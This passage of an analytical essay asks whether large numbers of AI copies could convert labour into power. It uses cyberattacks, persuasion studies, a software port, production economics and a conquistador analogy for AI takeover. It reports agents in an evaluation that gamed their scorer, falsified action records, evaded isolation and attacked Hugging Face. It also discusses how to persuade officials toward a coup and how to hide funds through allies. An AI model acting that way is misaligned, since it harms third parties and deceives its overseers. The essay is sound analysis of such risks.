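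These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% as one company's estimate. But Beaumont's point about existing tools undermines Anthropic's publicity more than it undermines the volume view. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. If so, the AI's main contribution was doing a lot of ordinary work quickly. The group also did not control its workforce. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, which stopped their work.

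### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents organized an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human asking them to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to join the attack.

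#### How the agents came to share an aim

The agents wanted the same thing without being persuaded, because about 95% of them were copies of one research model and OpenAI had given all of them problems from the same test, ExploitGym. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its problems are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible problems looked for a way to cheat. When they found one another, they saw that a general method of fooling the automatic scorer would help them all.

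An agent stuck on an impossible problem posted a request for ideas on the board on the evening of July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages there. OpenAI had erased an earlier board two days before, when it replaced the system agents had been using to leave messages.

This supports Karnofsky's premise that AI copies could act together, which he did little to defend. But the agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate, because they came from one developer and had closely related problems. Copies doing accounting for one company and copies doing drug research for another would have to agree on an aim before they could share methods. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them quicker to accept requests from strangers.

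Some agents even risked failing their own problems to get information for the group. Others sought out agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to take part in risky experiments. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent could not have reached. A human conspiracy would have trouble finding so many volunteers for experiments that might end their part in it, so copies may be better workers than people in this respect.

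#### Was any of it strategy?

One agent came close to being a strategist. It had a large budget, took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and then assigned others to three broad ways of deceiving the scorer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work traceable to it. Agents also developed rules for claiming tasks, pausing work and vetoing proposals, but these didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

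The agents targeted Hugging Face more because an opportunity arose than because the coordinator had planned it. Some agents thought the company might hold records that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 11 one of them posted a way to extract private files, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. This was an effective way to put labor behind a success, but it also meant that one agent's discovery redirected nearly everyone before anybody knew whether the target was worth the effort. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might connect to the test, although it thought this unlikely, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

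The agents also tried to conceal what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that METR studied contained falsified records of the agent's actions, and all of these were small tests. In the reasoning that METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and never gave deceiving people as a motive. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one of them didn't recognize this as a human response. It guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

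Early on July 12 many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis classified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. Losing the coordinators may have caused the drop, but the group also lost a large part of its workforce at the same time, and the attack had failed to produce anything useful about the scorer.

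METR's account may overstate how impressive and coordinated the agents' activity was. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They warn that these AI readers made mistakes and may have exaggerated.

The agents' largest mistake was to spend days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their problems without solving them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it had no easy way to tell the others whether the answer had passed. About 1,200 agents could divide up the search for ways around the scorer, but they never found a general one in the period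 METR studied, and they could have passed with the answers they already had.

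## Do persuasion and economic work turn volume into power?

AI copies can divide up persuasion and paid work about as easily as the search for software flaws, since each copy can take its own conversation or contract. But an attacker who takes over a server controls it immediately, while persuading a voter or finishing a program does not by itself give anyone control of anything. A million persuaded people might elect a president or only sign a petition that the president ignores.

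### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. In the average condition, their ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

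The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Extra training in persuasion raised a small open model, the kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. People without a large developer's hardware, including a plotter's opponents, could therefore run persuasive copies too.

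Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and prepare in advance.

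| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by 7 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject.

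The AI outperformed the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A single copy has this speed advantage in every conversation, so adding copies increases only the number of conversations.

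Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

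### What persuasion costs across a whole country

A persuader also has to get people to listen. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, an effect that fell to about 5 points after about a month.

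The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. The ads cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including 5 cents to run the model. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered that to $53, and recruiting from a pool of paid survey participants lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video ads costs $100.

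The comparison with video ads depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey carries over to real life, where people pay less attention. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbots' effect would carry over in full. At 14%, video ads would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbots.

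The estimate is more useful for showing where the money goes. Running the model accounts for 5 cents of the $3.68 price of a conversation, so even free copies of the model would lower that price by just over 1%. The rest pays for people's attention, which is also hard to buy in bulk. Fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw the paid offer had a conversation in which they wrote at least twice. The researchers estimate that showing that ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the same rates, this would cost only about $4 million, so a rich campaign would be limited by how few people are willing to talk.

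Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that chatbots now outperform campaign ads. On immigration, conversations with the models raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. If that lead lasted, the 57,000 votes might become about 86,000, still less than 0.1% of the audience.

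A small number of votes can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Even if the 57,000 votes were spread evenly across the country, about 3,000 would have been in Florida. But the other side would also have been campaigning, and in these experiments each participant heard only one persuader. If both sides use equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out.

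Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the companies that run them don't have to buy attention. Someone running an equal number of copies on rented servers would first have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in a 2026 preprint that when everyone can use persuasive AI, power may go to its suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for.

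### Winning over the few people who matter

A coup needs particular people, such as the commander of a garrison, and no number of persuaded strangers can replace them. Messages from strangers may go to an aide instead of the commander. He may also ignore a long argument from someone he doesn't know, whereas participants in the experiments were paid to read one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage over human strangers at persuasion may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A general already knows and trusts a president who has been promoting him for ten years.

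Skill matters more when the plan depends on a few people. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. If a plotter needs three particular officials and each decides independently, all three would agree about 11% of the time at the AI's rate and 1 to 4% of the time at the human rates. Committing treason is a much bigger step than changing one's mind about a policy, so the real chances would be far lower, but a better persuader's relative advantage would still be larger when the plot needs three people than when it needs one.

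Whom the persuader addresses also affects the result. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give money. In the second of two studies, talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while changes in opinion came mainly from people who didn't. Technique made only a modest difference, since all eight persuasion strategies tested raised signing by between 16 and 24 points.

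A plotter should therefore look for officials who already dislike the government and try to get them to act. Copies could do much of the searching by reading speeches and old correspondence for signs of resentment. But the experiments assigned people to conversations at random, so they did not test whether AI would choose its targets well. They were also a weak test of whether detailed knowledge of a target helps, because the models in the 2025 trials had mostly demographic and political information. Knowing about a general's debts or his grudge against the defense minister might help much more than knowing his age and party.

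### The port of Bun

Software probably provides the strongest evidence that copies can divide up economic work. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised copies of Claude as they translated all 535,496 lines of its code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, he used about 50 automated workflows, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, with other development on hold.

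The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the main part of the work. The copies worked in four groups of 16, each group with its own working version of the files, and Sumner told them not to run slow commands. Before a copy saved a change, the change went through two reviews meant to find faults. The copies finished translating in about two days, but none of the code compiled, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. They then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

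In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But there is independent evidence that the rewrite works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices.

The port was unusually easy to divide and check, because the old program showed what every part of the new one had to do and the compiler found many of the mistakes automatically. But extra copies would have helped little, because the project would have taken nine days even if the translation had been instant.

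Sumner also chose to translate this program, and that choice gave the work its value, because the copies could have translated a program that nobody used just as quickly. Willison quotes him as saying he was tired of "going to sleep worrying about crashes".

### More code, but few more results

Across the software industry, faster coding has led to much smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

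The same developers saved 180% more changes but started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Some of the extra changes may have been small or replaced larger ones, so the amount of useful code may have grown by less than 180%. Some projects may also reach users later.

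*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, shows a similar gap with a different method. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

Usage is flat because users have only so much time, and a new app mostly has to take it from another one. Better testing and review might help developers release more of what they write, but wouldn't give users more time. A company can still grow rich by taking its rivals' customers. If every company has the same agents, however, they may all work harder for the same number of users, much as rival campaigns with equal chatbots compete for the same voters.

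Research also requires much more than working quickly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

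Two papers are a small sample, but they make a useful comparison with the Bun port. Both jobs came with a clear assignment. The copies working on the port could check each piece against the old program, but the research agents had no existing answer to compare theirs with and had to decide for themselves which experiments would settle the question. More engineers would not have helped them, since they had already finished the engineering.

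### Weak-link production

Economists call a production process weak-link when its scarcest or worst-performed task limits the whole. In the simplest version, each product needs one unit of every input, so a bakery with a thousand bags of flour and one oven can bake only as much bread as the oven holds. The limit here comes from quantity, whereas Kremer's O-ring model, described earlier, multiplies the quality of different tasks together.

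Most production is less rigid than the bakery, because a plentiful input can partly replace a scarce one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs cannot replace each other, and as the elasticity grows toward infinity, they become interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software, which is low enough that neither easily replaces the other.

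A standard formula shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of AI effort and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and suppose for illustration that they have equal weight. With elasticity σ, the exponent on each input is (σ − 1)/σ, which equals −3 when σ is 0.25. This gives

output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

As A grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. With H still at 1, output can therefore never exceed 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26.

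| AI effort | Output with the same human effort | Output with twice the human effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 2.52 |

Multiplying AI effort by a thousand raises output by only 26%, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first doubling. Once AI effort is plentiful, doubling human effort doubles output. The maximum gain from AI effort depends on the weights, which are invented for this example. If human effort had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, unlimited AI effort could raise output to about 2.15 times its original level.

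The elasticity describes how people used AI tools over a particular period, and it could change. If copies learn to review and release software, not just write it, work that used to count as human effort becomes AI effort, and the limit rises or moves to another task. Copies already did the reviewing in the port of Bun. In Karnofsky's virtual economy, copies can do every remote job, so they wouldn't need to wait for human colleagues. They would still need human customers or something to trade with one another, and they would depend on people for chips and electricity until they could make their own.

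### Is choosing what to work on the weak link?

The judgment view would be much stronger if the scarce human effort in these studies went mainly into deciding what to do, but the evidence for this is mixed. An elasticity between AI and human effort does not identify which human task delays the work. For example, a software release may be late because nobody has tested it on old phones, and hiring ten more testers would fix that without anyone making a better decision.

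App usage offers more support. New apps may find few users because their makers built things that hardly anyone wanted, in which case choosing better would be worth more than coding faster. Or most new apps may be good, but people have no more time to spend on apps. Demirer and colleagues' totals are consistent with both explanations.

Someone else chose the question in the research test, so the agents failed while trying to answer it, not in choosing the overall aim. This fits a broader version of the judgment view, in which a project needs good choices throughout and not only at the start. The result is a problem for any plan to give a million copies one wise instruction and leave the rest to them.

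What limits a project also changes as it goes on. A company with no product may most need a good idea, and a year later it may most need a factory. A group trying to take power through economic growth would have to notice each change and reassign its workers. With enough copies, it could work on every likely limit at once. Most of that effort would be wasted, but the group might be able to afford this when labor is cheap. This approach doesn't help when the limit is a missing permit, a lack of customers or a person who won't cooperate.

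### Buying judgment

Defenders of the volume view can reply that copies with enough money don't need good judgment because they can hire people who have it. Anthropic did something like this when it bought Bun and hired Sumner and his colleagues, who knew the program's weaknesses better than any outsider. A group seeking power could similarly hire former ministers, campaign managers and retired generals.

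Money can also ease some other limits on persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, offering people $1 to talk lowered the total cost of a conversation from $3.68 to $2.64. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that the companies, campaigns and governments with the most resources could gain the most from persuasive AI, because they can most easily get the best systems and use them widely. Rich contenders can also survive mistakes that would ruin poor ones, so they may get several attempts.

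Choosing an adviser is often easier than choosing an untried plan, because an adviser may have a track record. Even an employer who knows little about politics can treat a campaign manager's six wins in difficult elections as some evidence of skill. But few people have any experience with coups, and most of those who do will have attracted the attention of the security services. Copies with poor judgment might also hire whoever sounds most confident.

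Secrecy makes hiring harder still. An adviser can help buy a data center without knowing its purpose, but can't give good advice on which general to approach for a coup without learning that one is planned. Each extra adviser or recruit also makes exposure more likely. A company that wants favorable laws avoids this risk because it can hire lobbyists openly. Wealth is therefore easier to turn into legal influence than into an illegal seizure of power, at least until its holder has enough influence to change the law.

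Keeping and using the money depends on other people's cooperation. A government can freeze a bank account or take over a data center, and a bank may refuse a payment it finds suspicious. Copies acting in secret would probably also need human allies to hold property for them. An ally with $10 billion in his own account might decide to keep it, and the copies would probably be unable to sue him without exposing themselves. They could divide the money among a hundred allies to limit the loss from any one theft, but then a hundred people might report them.

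## What let small expeditions conquer large states?

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. He described three expeditions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec Empire of several million people fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

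Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it became more powerful than everyone else combined. They reasoned that China is far more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would need to be more capable than China.

Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left, even though they knew the country much better than the Spanish did. He attributes the rest to "strategic and diplomatic cunning." The conquerors knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He suggests they learned this from experience, since Pizarro could study what Cortés had done and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades.

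If Kokotajlo is right, three impressive examples support the judgment view. He had read only Wikipedia when he wrote the essay, but he later read several histories and said his argument held up. But historians of Mexico disagree with him about who made the important decisions.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had sent Cortés to the mainland but had not authorized a conquest. Cortés ignored his orders. He founded the town of Vera Cruz, appointed a council that gave him permission to march inland, and scuttled his ships so that his men could not desert. He also allied with the Totonacs of Cempoala, who paid tribute to the Aztecs and resented it. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, he reported that he set out in August with 15 horsemen and 300 infantry, leaving 150 men at Vera Cruz.

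#### The alliance with Tlaxcala

Cortés's route passed through Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had been fighting the Aztecs for nearly sixty years. He knew this, but he began by attacking the Tlaxcalans. According to a 2007 *Military History* article on HistoryNet, they placed a small party in his path to test his intentions, and he sent horsemen to seize it. About 3,000 warriors then ambushed him. His easy victories on the coast had misled him, because most of the Maya he fought there were conscripts.

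After several days of fighting, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. The article estimates that their porters could have carried only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. Many of the men wanted to go back to the coast. The Tlaxcalans could have won by surrounding the camp and waiting.

Instead, their rulers ordered the army to stop. The anthropologist Ross Hassig describes a rivalry between two of the provinces in *Xicotencatl*. Xicotencatl the Younger commanded the army, so a victory would have strengthened him against Maxixcatl, the king who controlled the main market. Xicotencatl ignored the order four times and gave up only when an allied city and one of the provinces withdrew their soldiers.

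The rulers also had a strategic reason to stop fighting the Spaniards. The Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala, and the HistoryNet article estimates that it was perhaps no more than twenty years from defeat. Killing the Spaniards would not have changed that. But the Tlaxcalans had seen guns and crossbows break up their own formations. If the surviving 250 Spaniards did the same to the Aztecs, thousands of Tlaxcalan warriors could attack through the gaps.

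A different article on HistoryNet gives Cortés more credit, saying he understood how badly he needed allies and had tremendous success in winning them. He did keep asking for peace while the fighting went on, but the rulers of Tlaxcala made the decision that saved his expedition. Cortés had little choice about staying, because if he had retreated, the Totonacs might have turned on him and Velázquez would probably have executed him.

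#### Moctezuma and the expulsion

In November 1519, the Spaniards and several thousand Tlaxcalans entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés claimed that he soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Many historians doubt that this happened so early. The historian Federico Navarrete (2021) adds in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* that Moctezuma probably never surrendered to Spain. Cortés had a legal motive to invent a surrender, because he could then call the Aztecs rebels when they fought back.

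The following spring, Velázquez sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés left a garrison in the capital, marched to the coast with a much smaller force and defeated Narváez in a surprise attack at night. He then recruited most of the defeated soldiers by promising them riches. Recruiting them was probably his best decision of the war, and it more than doubled the number of Spaniards he led.

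The officer Cortés had left in charge massacred unarmed people at a religious festival, and the city's people rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned and was trapped with his men. Moctezuma died, though accounts disagree about who killed him, and the Aztecs chose a new emperor who wanted to fight. On the night of June 30, 1520, the Spaniards and their allies fought their way out. Estimates of the Spanish dead range from about 400 to 1,200.

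For a second time, Tlaxcala could have destroyed what was left of the expedition. Xicotencatl advised the rulers not to renew the alliance, but they rejected his advice. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* says that the survivors complained about having to pay for food and water with the gold they had saved, until the chiefs came to assure them of Tlaxcala's loyalty. The Tlaxcalans also demanded more in return for continuing the alliance, according to Navarrete.

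#### The siege

Cortés now wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but in Navarrete's account his allies suggested or imposed a slower plan. The coalition spent months attacking the cities that paid tribute to the Aztecs, first in the valleys of Puebla and Morelos and then in the Valley of Mexico. Each victory weakened the capital and let the allies install friendly rulers, who brought more soldiers. The campaign also broke up the tribute network that Cortés had hoped to take over. If Navarrete is right, the strategy that produced the huge final army went against Cortés's interests.

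The siege of Tenochtitlán began in May 1521 and nearly failed at the end of June, when the Aztecs defeated an assault on the city. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) reports that the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and that tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies then went home. Cortés reported that 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand allies were killed (reproduced in Fitch, *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards*, 2004). The allies came back in July, when hunger and smallpox had weakened the defenders, and the city surrendered on August 13.

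During the June defeat, Aztec warriors were dragging Cortés away when a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea freed him and died doing it. The allies left when the attack was going badly and returned when it was going well, so they might have finished the siege without Cortés. This casts doubt on the claim in Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* that the whole conquest depended on his rescue.

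Spanish and indigenous numbers differed greatly during the war. All the figures are rough because the conquistadors exaggerated in the hope of rewards from the Crown.

| Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous allies with them |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, April 1519 | About 500 | None |
| March inland, August 1519 | About 300 | 50 warriors and 200 porters |
| Peace with Tlaxcala, September 1519 | About 250 | Under 100 warriors, plus porters |
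| Arrival in Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | 250–400 | Several thousand |
| Expulsion, June 1520 | 1,000–2,000 | Perhaps 12,000 |
| Retreat to Tlaxcala, July 1520 | About 600 | About 800 |
| Siege, May 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 |

### Who was using whom?

Navarrete (2021), in *¿Qué tipo de guerra fue la llamada conquista?*, estimates that during the siege the coalition had more than 100,000 fighters and the Aztecs and their few remaining allies had about 50,000. He argues that in a war on this scale, population, food and the ability to mobilize soldiers matter more than better weapons or a commander's cunning. For 25 of the 28 months, the Spaniards ate what their hosts gave them. Each of the main allied states supplied at least ten times as many fighters and assistants as there were Spaniards.

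Hassig similarly concludes in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest* that the conquest was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. Another historian, Matthew Restall, has pointed out that Spanish soldiers often cared more about capturing slaves than about beating the enemy, which they left to their allies.

These historians' accounts partly support the volume view, because the larger army won. They also challenge Kokotajlo's claim about cunning. Navarrete notes that Cortés learned everything he knew about Mexican politics from local people through his interpreter, Malintzin, so he could hardly have understood it better than they did. Navarrete thinks that, at most, Cortés agreed on shared aims with his allies, coordinated attacks and arranged how to divide the loot.

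That is still a lot for one person to do among cities that distrusted each other. Navarrete also has to infer much of what the allied rulers intended, because the only first-hand accounts of the war are Spanish. He may understate Cortés's role, which Cortés himself exaggerated.

Tlaxcala used the desperate Spaniards against an enemy it had been unable to defeat for sixty years, though it didn't set the Spaniards against one another. This partly answers Kokotajlo, who was astonished that the conquistadors could divide the locals while fighting among themselves, and wondered why no local ruler had exploited the Spaniards' quarrels instead. It also weakens his thought experiment about the 500 local warriors. If they had been Tlaxcalans, they would already have had a large army behind them, and Spanish guns and horses might have been most of what they lacked.

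The Tlaxcalans underestimated what would happen afterwards. According to Oxford University Press, Mexico in August 1521 was very far from Spanish control, and Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were well placed to dominate the region. Spaniards and their indigenous allies fought wars for another 26 years. Over time, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of their former allies too. More Spaniards kept arriving, while epidemics killed much of the indigenous population.

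Cortés therefore won without a decisive strategic advantage. If Tlaxcala, Tetzcoco and the Aztecs had united against him at almost any time between 1519 and 1521, they could have killed every Spaniard in the country. They had been enemies or uneasy partners for decades, and they never united. Kokotajlo's objection to the combined-power view still holds despite the historians' criticism, because a conqueror has to beat only the rivals who actually cooperate against him.

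### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa is better evidence for the power of a single judgment. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war and was camped near the town of Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands. Pizarro promised peace, invited him to a meeting and ambushed him there. The emperor's army did not attack, perhaps because the soldiers feared the Spaniards' strange weapons or feared getting him killed. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then executed him, made alliances with local forces and took the capital, Cuzco.

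Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an ambush at Cajamarca. Seventeen more soldiers, a tenth of his force, would have made little difference, but attacking the Inca army in the open instead would probably have been fatal. Millions of people already obeyed the emperor, so by capturing him Pizarro gained control of that authority without having to build his own.

Holding Moctezuma had worked much less well, and the civil war in Peru helps explain why. When Moctezuma lost his authority, the Aztecs replaced him and kept fighting. In Peru, the obvious replacements belonged to the side Atahualpa had just defeated, and many of them welcomed his death. Pizarro's men installed one of them, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler. He later rebelled and, in Kokotajlo's summary, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not fully control the region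 until 1572.

In the Indian Ocean, Afonso had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. His main advantage was at sea, where Portuguese warships could beat almost anything in the region. He could concentrate his thousand men against one port at a time, and if an attack failed he could usually sail away and try again, which he couldn't have done after losing a battle far inland. He took Goa early in 1510, and a much larger army drove him out within months, but he recaptured the city in November.

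Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not gain lasting control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to say that Afonso had carried out his plan to control the region's strategic ports by 1513.

Capturing ports is also a smaller feat than conquering empires. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso still won battles against much larger forces, and that Malacca, which he captured in 1511, was a state in its own right. This shows that a small force can beat a big one, but Portugal never came close to ruling Persia, India or the Ottoman Empire. Their rulers could lose a harbor and remain far more powerful on land than the Portuguese.

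### How much did disease matter?

Readers of the essay objected that European diseases, to which people in the Americas had no immunity, were a major reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro but played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had made much progress before it arrived.

The dates support him on that last point. Smallpox probably reached Mexico with Narváez's expedition in 1520, months after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and entered the capital. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor and weakened the city before and during the siege. It also killed many of the attackers, nearly all of whom were indigenous.

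Kokotajlo also argued from how heavily Cortés was outnumbered. If the Aztec Empire had 5 million people, it had 10,000 for every man Cortés landed with, and it would still have had 1,000 for each if disease had killed 90% of them. A critic answered that a society losing so many people, including its leaders, may become unable to organize any resistance. But the empire's whole population shouldn't be compared with Cortés's 500 men, because many of its subjects ended up fighting on his side. By the siege, his coalition was about twice as large as the army defending the city.

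Disease probably mattered more in Peru. During the 1520s an epidemic, usually identified by historians as smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war, and the empire was still divided when Pizarro arrived. The epidemic had passed before Cajamarca, but Pizarro was able to exploit the division it had caused.

In response to critics, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion about such conquests to "times of chaos and disruption," but he withdrew this condition after reading more history. The condition was right, as long as chaos includes ordinary political divisions. Peru had a civil war, and Mexico had a rivalry that began before most of the people fighting in it were born. Divisions like these are common, so the condition does not make his warning much less worrying.

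Afonso's case doesn't fully answer the objection about disease, because the only one of the three cases without an epidemic is also the only one in which nobody conquered a large state.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies in his essay that the examples are cherry-picked. He thinks three such conquerors from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and he says the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. After reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a third case and then found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, so his search cannot show how often similar expeditions failed.

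Failures are easy to find once one looks for them.

| Expedition | Men | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba to Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | Maya warriors killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds |
| Pizarro's first voyage, 1524–25 | About 80 | He turned back because of hunger and attacks |
| Pizarro's second voyage, 1526–28 | About 160 | Most of the men gave up, but he found an Inca city |
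| Narváez to Florida, 1528 | About 300 marched inland | Four eventually reached Mexico |
| De Soto to North America, 1539–43 | Over 600 | He died, about half survived, and they found no empire |

A few successes are not surprising if enough expeditions try. If twenty expeditions each had an independent 10% chance of conquering a large state, the chance that at least two succeeded would be about 61%. Their leaders would look brilliant afterwards even if they had been no better than the leaders who failed. The real numbers are unknown, and success rates surely varied a great deal from place to place.

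Narváez failed in Florida partly because of poor judgment. He sent his ships along the coast to look for a harbor while he marched inland, and the two groups never found each other. Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, one of the four survivors, wrote that he had argued against the plan. Narváez had also lost to Cortés in 1520, despite having far more men. But better decisions in Florida might have done no more than get his men home alive, because he found no rich state to capture there and no powerful neighbor that needed his help against one.

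Judgment explains less about Hernando de Soto's failure. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks made the difference. He also had over 200 horses and more than three times as many soldiers as Pizarro. He repeatedly used Pizarro's method of taking a chief hostage and making demands through him. But each chief ruled a fairly small area, so a hostage brought him food and porters only until he reached the next chief's land. De Soto chose a poor target, but nobody in Spain knew where the rich states were, or whether any were left to find.

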